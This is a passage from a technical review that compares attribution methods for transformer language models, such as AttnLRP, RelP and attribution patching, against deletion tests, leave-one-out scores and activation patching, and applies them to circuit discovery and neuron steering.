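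AttnLRP scored highest on both tasks. Its score was 45% higher than CP-LRP's on IMDB reviews and 39% higher on Wikipedia. These leads were far larger than the margins of error, which were about 0.05 on IMDB and 0.13 on Wikipedia.

The comparison with gradient×input is the most informative, because AttnLRP is the same calculation with a few quantities held constant, such as the normalisation divisor and half of each product. These changes turned a nearly random ranking into the best one, which is good evidence that raw gradients are misleading in this model and that AttnLRP's changes help.

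AttnLRP's result on the input tests is weaker evidence that its scores describe the whole computation, because a method can rank tokens well without accounting for much of the network. Gradient-weighted rollout, for example, leaves out the MLP blocks, yet on Wikipedia it reached 90% of AttnLRP's score and beat CP-LRP.

Achtibat and colleagues tuned the settings of SmoothGrad, AtMan and the rollout methods on part of the data, so poor default settings did not lower the scores of these competing methods. But they replaced tokens in only one way, so the scores don't show whether the methods would rank the same under a different replacement.

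### Adding relevance for positions

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP, which adds relevance for token positions, with AttnLRP on several Llama models. Their "generation" test started from an empty text and restored the most relevant tokens first. They measured how strongly the model's original answer returned and how far its output remained from that for the full text. The table gives the results for LLaMA 2-7B after fine-tuning on IMDB.

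| Method | Strength of the answer (higher is better) | Error in the output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.63 |
| PA-LRP, positions only | 0.771 | 6.79 |
| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.52 |
| PA-LRP without the positive-only sum | 0.759 | 7.12 |

PA-LRP beat AttnLRP on both measures, but its advantage depends partly on how it combines relevance after the backward pass. It normally adds up only the positive relevance a token receives across layers. Without that step (last row), it still had a smaller error than AttnLRP but did worse on the strength of the answer. The reason for PA-LRP's advantage is unclear because the comparison has no version of AttnLRP that combines relevance in the same way.

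Bakish and colleagues were surprised that the positions-only variant did about as well as AttnLRP, and took this as a sign that positions carry much of the signal. The rule for rotary encodings may also explain the result, because it gives a position half the relevance of the token's rotated query plus half that of its rotated key. The positions-only score therefore largely reflects the relevance of the token's queries and keys, which depend on the word as well as its position. Deleting tokens cannot separate the effect of the word from that of its position, because each deletion removes both.

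The gains also varied. On Tiny-LLaMA, a smaller model, PA-LRP reduced the error in the generation test by 39%. The paper gives 51%, but that is the reduction for the positions-only variant. In the pruning test, which removes the least relevant tokens first, AttnLRP had a slightly smaller error on that model than PA-LRP (4.03 against 4.08).

Bakish and colleagues also tested LLaMA 3-8B without fine-tuning. PA-LRP raised the strength of the answer from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions, but only from 0.559 to 0.562 when the model predicted the next word of Wikipedia text. They suggest that shifts in relevance affect the prediction less in long texts.

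### Finding the answer in a passage

Other tests check whether the tokens with high relevance are the ones a person would expect. SQuAD v2 is a collection of questions about short passages, with the correct answer marked in the text. Achtibat and colleagues explained correct answers from two models and recorded how often the token with the highest relevance was inside the marked answer. They also measured overlap, the number of tokens that have positive relevance and are in the answer, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions.

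| Method | Mixtral 8x7b: top token | Mixtral 8x7b: overlap | Flan-T5-XL: top token | Flan-T5-XL: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

These scores measure plausibility, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge. The test assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer, which they say is not entirely accurate but good enough to reveal a trend. A model also needs the question to select which part of the passage to copy, and the test gives a method no credit for finding the words that guided that selection.

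AtMan and Grad-CAM located answers well on SQuAD, but in the deletion test on film reviews their rankings did worse than a random one. The two tests used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is still a reason not to treat the SQuAD scores as further evidence of faithfulness.

CP-LRP almost matched AttnLRP on Flan-T5-XL but fell far behind on Mixtral, which Achtibat and colleagues attribute to Mixtral's gates and expert routing.

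Lee and Millan Arias used SQuAD v2 to test DynamicLRP, their version of LRP for arbitrary architectures. The token with the most relevance lay inside the marked answer in 93.70% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large. It lay inside the model's own answer in 97.47% and 98.64% of cases, respectively. The second comparison is a better test, because an explanation should also account for the model's mistakes.

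However, these two models answer by scoring each token in the passage as a possible start or end of the answer. The residual stream carries the token's own embedding directly to the score being explained, which gives that token an advantage over every other. Lee and Millan Arias present the results as evidence of faithfulness, but in their own tests they compared DynamicLRP with other methods only on images, so it is unclear how well a simpler method would have scored on the same text.

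### Subject-verb agreement

Arras and colleagues use a narrower answer key, the subject of a verb. Their benchmark contains about 29,000 samples of real English text, and they identified the subjects with a grammatical parser. They use each attribution method to explain the difference between the logits of the verb's singular and plural forms.

Suppose a method explains "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with these scores: 0.5 for "The", 2 for "keys", 0 for "to", −0.5 for "the" and 2.5 for "cabinet". The benchmark's four metrics would rate it as follows:

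- **Top-2 accuracy** is 1, because "keys" is among the two highest-ranked tokens.
- **Reciprocal rank** is 1/2, because "keys" ranks second.
- **Relevance mass accuracy** is 0.4, because "keys" holds 2 of the 5 units of positive relevance.
- **Per-token accuracy** is 0.6. This metric expects a positive score for the subject and zero or negative scores for everything else, and three of the five tokens meet that expectation.

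The comparison included two versions of LRP, two gradient methods and ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit treats attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants, as CP-LRP does, but unlike CP-LRP it leaves each MLP block's contribution with that block instead of tracing it back to the words. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for all six models. Arras and colleagues did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT because BERT places its normalisation layers differently.

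| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
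| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP led clearly on the Llama models, while ALTI-Logit led on GPT-2, where AttnLRP also trailed CP-LRP. On BERT-base, the plain gradient was slightly ahead of AttnLRP. Top-2 accuracy and relevance mass gave broadly similar results within each model family.

Per-token accuracy did not work as a metric, with almost every method scoring below the random baseline of 0.5. Only gradient×input stayed near or above it. The plain gradient scored 0.041 on BERT because its scores are never negative, so it counted as correct only on the subject itself. Arras and colleagues conclude that the sign of relevance does not switch neatly between the subject and the other words.

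The researchers could not explain why the results differed so much between model families, which share most of their components. Llama's gates may be one cause, because AttnLRP and CP-LRP handle them differently, but AttnLRP also beat CP-LRP on BERT, which has no such gates. In heat-maps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the special token that marks the beginning of the text, which would push the subject down the ranking. This might explain ALTI-Logit's lower test scores on Llama, but not why AttnLRP fell behind CP-LRP on GPT-2.

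The benchmark also treats the verb's subject as the correct answer, but the model may rely on other words. In "These sheep", for example, only "These" shows that the subject is plural, so a method that faithfully credited that word would score worse. Even AttnLRP on Llama-3.2-1B placed only 39% of its positive relevance on the subject. That is about three times the subject's share of the tokens, but the benchmark cannot show whether the other 61% reflects words the model used or errors by AttnLRP.

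Small errors in the answer key can also change the results. An earlier benchmark by ALTI-Logit's designers took the first subject in a sentence as the answer, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank was about 0.60 on that benchmark and 0.81 on the corrected one, a larger difference than its lead over AttnLRP on the same model. The corrected key relies on an automatic parser, which also makes mistakes, but Arras and colleagues doubt that these affect the comparison much.

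A more direct check would be to change "keys" to "key" and measure how much the gap between the two logits moves. If the gap barely moved in some sentences, the subject would be the wrong reference answer for them.

### The order of multiplication

You et al. judged LRP against leave-one-out scores, which need no list of correct words. They first object that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a network groups its multiplications. In the earlier 2 × 3 × 4 example, the half-and-half rule gave the factors 6, 6 and 12 under one grouping and 12, 6 and 6 under the other.

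This happens because the rule handles two factors at a time. Achtibat and colleagues' general rule for a product of N factors gives each factor 1/N of the relevance, so if the network multiplied all three numbers in one step, each would receive 8. These are also the Shapley values, because the product stays at zero until the last missing factor is restored, and each factor is restored last in a third of the possible orders. Achtibat and colleagues justified the equal split with Shapley values, but that justification doesn't hold when a network performs several multiplications in sequence.

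Attention without softmax is a product of this kind. The network can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same output, but the order changes how relevance is divided. Multiplying queries by keys first gives the values half the relevance and the queries and keys a quarter each. Multiplying keys by values first gives the queries half and the keys and values a quarter each.

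A study by You and colleagues tested this on two small networks that shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Both classified 14-by-14-pixel images of handwritten digits with about 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. Integrated gradients, which depends only on the function a network computes, gave identical scores for both.

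Both methods did worse when compared with leave-one-out scores. AttnLRP's correlation with those scores was 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other, while integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 in both. Consistency between equivalent networks therefore didn't make a method good at predicting the effect of removing a pixel. The −0.37 is hard to interpret because the study scaled each set of scores to sum to one. Dividing by a negative total would reverse the sign of every score in a set, and so reverse the sign of the correlation.

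The experiment proves that AttnLRP can depend on the order of multiplication, but it doesn't show how much this matters in practice. An ordinary transformer applies softmax between the two multiplications, so regrouping them would change the output.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

You and colleagues then tested BERT-base, a 12-layer model that processes a whole text at once. They used versions fine-tuned to classify single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) and full reviews from IMDB. To compute a leave-one-out score, they hid one token from the attention layers and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. For each text, they correlated these scores with each method's attributions, then averaged the correlations across texts.

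They also ran the deletion test and measured the area between its two curves. The table shows both results, including the deletion result for the leave-one-out scores themselves.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
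| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out scores much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but the two were almost equal on IMDB. Neither is a close substitute for removing tokens. CP-LRP's correlation of 0.52 on SST means that its scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in leave-one-out scores, and on IMDB they account for about 7%.

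You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement to its softmax rule. The rule relies on slopes at the current attention logits, which can be poor predictors of what happens when a token is removed. However, the comparison with CP-LRP doesn't isolate this rule, because CP-LRP also gives the values all the relevance from each attention step, while AttnLRP gives them half. Either difference, or both together, could explain the result.

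To locate the problem, the researchers replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in only some layers. On SST, switching the last six of the twelve layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly higher than switching all twelve did. Switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. You et al. conclude that most of the error arises in the middle and later layers.

The IMDB results fit that conclusion less well. Switching the first seven layers gave a correlation of 0.30, while switching only the last two lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. No single division of the layers worked best on both datasets, even though both models had the same architecture.

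### Two standards that conflict

On IMDB, leave-one-out scores did less than half as well on the deletion test as either version of LRP, even though leave-one-out is supposed to be the standard in this comparison. The deletion test and agreement with leave-one-out scores therefore can't both be reliable measures of faithfulness here, because LRP scores far higher on the test than the standard it is supposed to match.

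The layer experiment shows the same conflict. When You and colleagues changed the rule for the last two layers on IMDB, agreement with leave-one-out scores fell, but the deletion score improved from 6.36 to 6.67.

Redundancy is a likely cause of the disagreement between LRP and leave-one-out scores. A long review usually repeats its verdict, so removing any single word barely changes the model's output, while LRP can still assign relevance to each repetition.

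The set-up may also exaggerate the conflict. For IMDB, You and colleagues computed leave-one-out scores for single tokens but ran the deletion test on blocks of 16 tokens to save time. Single-token scores need not add up to the effect of removing a whole block. On SST, where both measurements used single tokens, the three deletion scores were almost equal. But SST texts are also much shorter and probably less repetitive, so these results cannot show whether the conflict on IMDB comes from the block deletion or from the texts themselves.

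Even on SST, the best method depended on the order of removal. When the researchers removed the most relevant tokens first, AttnLRP lowered the logit most, to an average of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP and 0.33 for leave-one-out scores. When they removed the least relevant tokens first, leave-one-out scores kept the logit highest, at 1.11, followed by CP-LRP at 1.00 and AttnLRP at 0.88. AttnLRP was therefore better than CP-LRP at finding a group of words that the prediction depended on, but worse at finding words the model could do without.

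The deletion results also differ from those for LLaMA 2. On IMDB reviews, AttnLRP beat CP-LRP by 45% in LLaMA 2 but trailed it by 6% in BERT. The two studies' raw scores aren't comparable because the studies used different models and removed tokens differently. Still, the reversal shows that the 2024 ranking does not hold for every transformer.

You et al. acknowledge that their results cover only BERT and small artificial networks, and that hiding tokens can produce inputs unlike the model's training data. Unlike current chatbots, BERT reads in both directions and does not generate text word by word. The study is therefore better evidence that two common standards can disagree than evidence about which version of LRP suits a modern language model.

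### Tests on newer models

Research from 2026 uses newer models but often leaves LRP out of the comparison. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LTP, a method closely related to AttnLRP. LTP treats softmax as AttnLRP does but lets the user choose how to divide the score among queries, keys and values, and between the two sides of a gate. Giving half to the values, a quarter each to the queries and keys, and half to each side of a gate would reproduce AttnLRP's shares.

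The test on Llama-3.1-8B removed tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros. One measurement removed the most important tokens, and the other removed all the others. The table shows the gap between the probabilities that the correct answer kept in the two cases, averaged over different numbers of tokens. A larger gap is better.

| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
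|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention to each token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient×input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP scored best on all three tasks, which suggests that this way of handling attention still works in a newer model. But the comparison didn't include AttnLRP, so the results don't show whether adjustable shares work better than AttnLRP's fixed ones. On questions about a passage, averaging the model's attention weights did almost as well as LTP, so a deletion test on that task can hardly distinguish a detailed explanation of the network's computation from a record of where it attended.

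Text tests are also as sensitive as image tests to what replaces the removed input. *ICE* (2026) compared explanations with random ones, either deleting words or filling the gaps with retrieved text. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, attention-based explanations of Llama 3.2 beat random ones in 86.4% of comparisons when the test deleted words, but in only 42.6% when it filled the gaps. On long IMDB reviews the effect reversed, and the win rates for Llama 3.2 were 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with filled gaps. *ICE* tested attention and gradients but not LRP, so it is unknown whether LRP would keep its lead if the replacement changed.

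Huang and Chan's test keeps or removes words at random, with probabilities based on the words' scores. After they equalised the amount of text kept, most methods beat random scores only when the model could see more than about half of the text. They could not tell whether the model needed the extra words as context or the methods had ranked the most important words badly.

They also ran a version of the test that held the attention weights at their original values. CP-LRP also treats these weights as fixed, so this version would probably favour it over AttnLRP. The ordinary test lets attention change when words are removed. Neither version is wrong, but the fixed-attention test measures what a word contributes through the model's existing pattern of attention, while the ordinary test also includes the word's influence on that pattern.

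In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to mistakes that newer models such as Qwen3 made on standard benchmarks. They wanted to explain why a model preferred a wrong token to one that would have led it back toward the right answer. They chose AttnLRP for its faithfulness, citing the 2024 results. Its scores were informative for some mistakes but not others.

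## Whether relevance predicts interventions inside a language model

On the most modest view of LRP, relevance is a prediction of what an intervention on the network would do. The prediction takes little compute, and LRP should be trusted only as far as its predictions are accurate. On this view, the scores need not sum to the output, and two equivalent networks can get different scores, as long as each network's scores predict its own behaviour under intervention. Researchers can check this by intervening on a sample of components and comparing the results with the predictions.

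Forecasts of an intervention's effect are most useful inside a model, where researchers want to know which attention heads or neurons produce a behaviour. A model has far more internal activations than input tokens, so testing each one takes a lot of compute. Unlike with words, people also have no prior idea which neurons should matter.

### Activation patching

Given the text "After Tom and Mary went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", a competent language model predicts "Mary". If the two names trade places, it predicts "Tom". This task is known as indirect object identification (IOI), because the missing word names the person who receives the book. Activation patching uses such a pair of prompts to test one component, such as an MLP block:

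1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "Tom".
2. Run it on the prompt with the names swapped (the patch prompt) and store the component's activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one. Record how much the gap between the logits changes.

With L for the gap and n for the component's activation, the formula is:

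Effect of n = L(original prompt, with n set to its value on the patch prompt) − L(original prompt)

If the gap is 4 on the original prompt and 1 after the patch, the effect is −3, so the component carries much of the information about which name to choose. Researchers usually average the effect over many pairs of prompts.

The replacement activation comes from a real run on a similar sentence, so it is less likely to disrupt the model than a row of zeros. But patching has the same problem with redundancy as leave-one-out scores. If two attention heads do the same job, patching only one of them may not change the output.

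The main drawback is the amount of computation, since every component needs its own run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron once per token, so patching them all would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

### Attribution patching and its failures

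Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by assuming that the output changes in a straight line:

Estimated effect of n = (n on the patch prompt − n on the original prompt) · (slope of L with respect to n on the original prompt)

This takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, however many components there are. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a neuron gets a high score when its activation differs between the two prompts and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference.

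Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention, where the slopes of softmax are close to zero. The earlier example had values of 1 and 5 and logits of 10 and 0. Patching the query so that the first logit falls to 0 raises the output by 2, but attribution patching estimates a rise of only 0.0018.

The other situation is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.5. If the slopes overstate the indirect effect by about 11%, the estimated indirect effect is −5 and the estimated total is zero.

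Kramár and colleagues corrected both problems. For queries and keys, they recompute the softmax with the patched value and use slopes only for the rest of the network. In the example, the attention weights change from about 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the correct rise of 2. To handle cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes an extra backward pass for each layer. They still recommend using the estimates only to decide which components to actually patch, starting with the highest-ranked.

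A later study traced most of the error to the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect as the estimate plus a correction for curvature, meaning the way the slope itself changes as the activation moves:

True effect = slope · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The curvature at the patched component was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network (correlation 0.04). Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the patch.

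They corrected the estimates in one step or five smaller steps. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
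| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The five-step correction removed most of the error on IOI in two of the three models, but it hardly helped on factual recall. Some patches therefore change the network too much for either slopes or curvature to predict the result. The errors can also make known parts of a mechanism easy to miss. Attribution patching ranked one GPT-2 head that detects repeated words 27th, although it ranked 7th by its true effect.

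Reliability also varies between models on similar tasks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in models that control robots. The two sets of results correlated at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5.

### How RelP uses LRP's coefficients

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but replace the slope with a coefficient from LRP. LRP gives an activation a relevance equal to its value times some number, and RelP (relevance patching) uses that number, ρ:

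RelP estimate for n = (n on the patch prompt − n on the original prompt) · ρ

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both prompts and store their activations.
2. Start a backward pass from the gap between the two logits on the original prompt.
3. During that pass, hold constant the quantities that LRP's rules treat as constants, such as the divisor in a normalisation layer. The slopes that result are the coefficients.
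4. Multiply each coefficient by the change in its activation between the prompts.

This also takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) patches in the other direction, inserting activations from the intact prompt into a run on the altered one, so it calculates the coefficients on the altered prompt.

Treating the divisor in a normalisation layer as a constant can predict a patch's effect better than using the true slope. In the earlier RMSNorm example, the activations are 3 and 4, the divisor is 3.54 and the first output is 0.85. The table compares two possible patches.

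| Patched activations | True change in the first output | Forecast from the slopes | Forecast with a constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −3 | 0.28 | 1.13 | 0.28 |
| 6 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

The first patch changes the pattern of the activations but not their overall size, so the divisor stays the same. The forecast with a constant divisor is therefore exact, while the slopes predict four times the true change. The second patch only doubles the size, which normalisation cancels out, and the slopes give the correct prediction. Two prompts that differ only in the order of two names probably produce activations of similar size, which would favour RelP.

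### The test on eight models

Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of IOI prompts from three sentence templates. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models, then measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with the effects of activation patching. In the table, AtP stands for attribution patching.

| Model | MLP outputs: RelP | AtP | Attention outputs: RelP | AtP | Residual stream: RelP | AtP |
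|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.992 | 0.195 | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.968 | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.993 | 0.551 | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.884 | 0.671 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.956 | 0.006 | 0.965 | 0.461 | 0.853 | 0.740 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.967 | 0.507 | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.898 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.948 | 0.501 | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.874 | 0.695 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.981 | 0.717 | 0.965 | 0.933 | 0.922 | 0.684 |
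| Qwen2-7B | 0.622 | 0.471 | 0.569 | 0.395 | 0.549 | 0.230 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.956 | 0.942 | 0.769 | 0.391 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. For MLP outputs, its average correlation was 0.93, against 0.48 for attribution patching. The gap was largest on GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was almost zero for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains on attention outputs were smaller, from an average of 0.82 to 0.91, mostly because attribution patching already worked well there in six of the models. Attribution patching did slightly better than RelP on GPT-2 Small.

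This is the most direct evidence that LRP's rules improve on the gradient inside a language model, because it compares both methods with real interventions. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates, and RelP's rule for linear layers is the same as the gradient's. In those models, the two methods differ only in how they treat the normalisation divisor and the activation functions, so the improvement must come from those rules.

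A high correlation doesn't show that the forecasts are the right size, since the correlation would be 1 even if every forecast were half the true effect. A few large effects can also dominate a correlation, so one badly estimated layer may account for much of the near-zero result on GPT-2 Large. Jafari and colleagues note that attribution patching is especially inaccurate on the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small, which acts almost like an extension of the word embeddings.

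RelP does much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, where its correlations mean that its estimates account for only about 30% to 39% of the variation in true effects. Qwen2-0.5B, from the same family, had correlations above 0.92 with the same rules, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the drop. If size is the reason, RelP's estimates could also be poor in today's much larger models, but one model isn't enough to tell.

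No one has yet settled how RelP compares with curvature corrections. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. They tested GIM, another method that changes how gradients pass backward. It estimated the effects of individual components less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, though they note that GIM has a different aim, finding faithful connections between components. RelP needs only one backward pass for all components, while the five-step correction needs ten for each attention head.

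### Circuits of features and neurons

A researcher who trusts the forecast can use it to assemble a circuit, the small set of components said to produce a behaviour. Two measures show whether the circuit works in the real model. Circuit faithfulness is how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left intact:

Circuit faithfulness = [L(circuit only) − L(nothing intact)] / [L(full model) − L(nothing intact)]

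The faithfulness test sets everything outside the circuit to its average activation. If the logit gap is 4 for the full model, 3.2 for the circuit alone and 0 when everything is averaged, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8. Completeness is the same formula applied to everything outside the circuit, so a score near 0 is best.

Jafari and colleagues used these measures to compare RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They built circuits from either neurons or the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. They found the circuits with 300 sentences and tested them on 100 others. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients when built from features and somewhat more faithful when built from neurons, though integrated gradients needed ten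 steps for each estimate. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, but it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used experiments on Llama 3.1 8B to challenge the common belief that individual neurons are a poor basis for circuits, which that gap had seemed to confirm. Earlier studies had often measured the output of an MLP block, after the block's last set of weights has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons just before that step, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

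They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. Most of the reduction in circuit size came from choosing a better part of the model to examine, though LRP's rules also contributed.

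The rules mattered less for larger components. On a benchmark of circuits made from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP and a version of attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08 across five tasks. Each did better on two tasks, and they tied on the fifth.

Arora and colleagues also found circuits without a patch prompt. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its coefficient. This score is the neuron's relevance, and it predicts the effect of setting the neuron to zero. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients to reach good faithfulness. This result matters in practice because researchers often can't construct a matching pair of prompts for the behaviour they want to study.

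Their rules divide relevance equally between the two sides of a gate to conserve the total. This equal split predicts the effects of some interventions better than others. Suppose the two sides are 2 and 3, so their product is 6, and both are proportional to one neuron's activation.

| Intervention on the neuron | True change in the product | Forecast from the slope | Forecast from the half-and-half rule |
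|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | −6 | −12 | −6 |
| Weaken it by 10% | −1.14 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

The half-and-half rule exactly predicts the effect of removing the neuron, but it predicts only about half the effect of a small change. Conservation makes predictions of complete removal more accurate but can make predictions of smaller changes less accurate.

### Steering the circuit for "Austin"

To test whether such circuits reveal intermediate steps of reasoning, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They kept the 257 neurons whose relevance was at least 0.5% of the total score being explained. They picked 23 of these by hand, using automatically written descriptions of what activates each neuron, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

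They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' labels, while steering the group labelled "state" left it unchanged. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. In a larger set of 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

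These interventions show that the chosen neurons can control the answer in the way their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence of whether the relevance scores are accurate, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions, not their rank. The other 234 neurons also had high relevance, and the six labelled groups don't explain what those neurons do.

### Relevance as a source of candidates

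Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) explicitly take the modest view in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They use RelP to generate hypotheses about which neurons matter, and accept a neuron only after testing it with an intervention. *CRANE* (2026), which uses LRP to look for neurons specific to one language, likewise describes relevance as a tool within its method.

Yao and colleagues studied Pythia-1b on prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", where the model should prefer "is" to "are". They measured a circuit's necessity by replacing its activations with their averages, and its sufficiency by replacing them with activations from the same sentence with a plural subject. Their final circuit had 18 neurons and one attention head. Using the average activations lowered the model's preference for the correct verb from 3.48 to 0.76, a drop of 78%, which is the circuit's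 necessity. Using the plural activations moved the preference to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have moved it to −3.48, so the circuit produced 83% of the full shift, which is its sufficiency.

The researchers also intervened on the same head together with all the neurons in the layers they had searched, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit. That gave 83% and 88%, only slightly more than the circuit alone. The circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%.

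Using relevance to predict the effects of interventions saved a great deal of time. Scoring every MLP neuron at one word position took about 40 seconds on one graphics processor, while each causal test took one or two seconds. Pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons, so testing them one at a time would have taken 1.5 to 3 days. The model has only 128 attention heads, so the researchers intervened on all of them.

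They also checked how much the neuron ranking depended on how they calculated it. One version of the score included a neuron's effects through later MLP blocks, and the other excluded them. The two versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. Integrated gradients and RelP shared 44 of their top 50. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 in each of these rankings.

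This agreement is between forecasts, not between forecasts and the results of interventions. The researchers had also already used RelP to find most of the 18 neurons, and they added a few others by hand after a different method had identified them. Still, the pattern suggests that the top of a relevance ranking is fairly robust and that the order further down depends heavily on technical choices.

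That limits what a short list can show when many neurons contribute. Early in training, Pythia-1b already handled agreement well, but the top 16 neurons supplied only 12% of the necessity and 18% of the sufficiency that the top 1,024 added to the attention heads. By the end of training, those shares had risen to 52% and 65%. Relevance is a good source of candidates at that point, but a short list from early training would leave out most of the mechanism.

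### Editing and pruning a model

LRP can also guide changes to a model. Achtibat and colleagues applied AttnLRP to Phi-1.5, a small language model, as it completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One neuron in layer 17 stood out for its high relevance. It was most active on sentences about cold weather, and its output weights favoured words such as "freezing" and "Arctic". For a prompt about children who love sugar, the most relevant neuron was in layer 18 and favoured words about sweets.

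The researchers switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified the candy neuron. The model then continued "Ice bears live in the" with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a third neuron, associated with dryness and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

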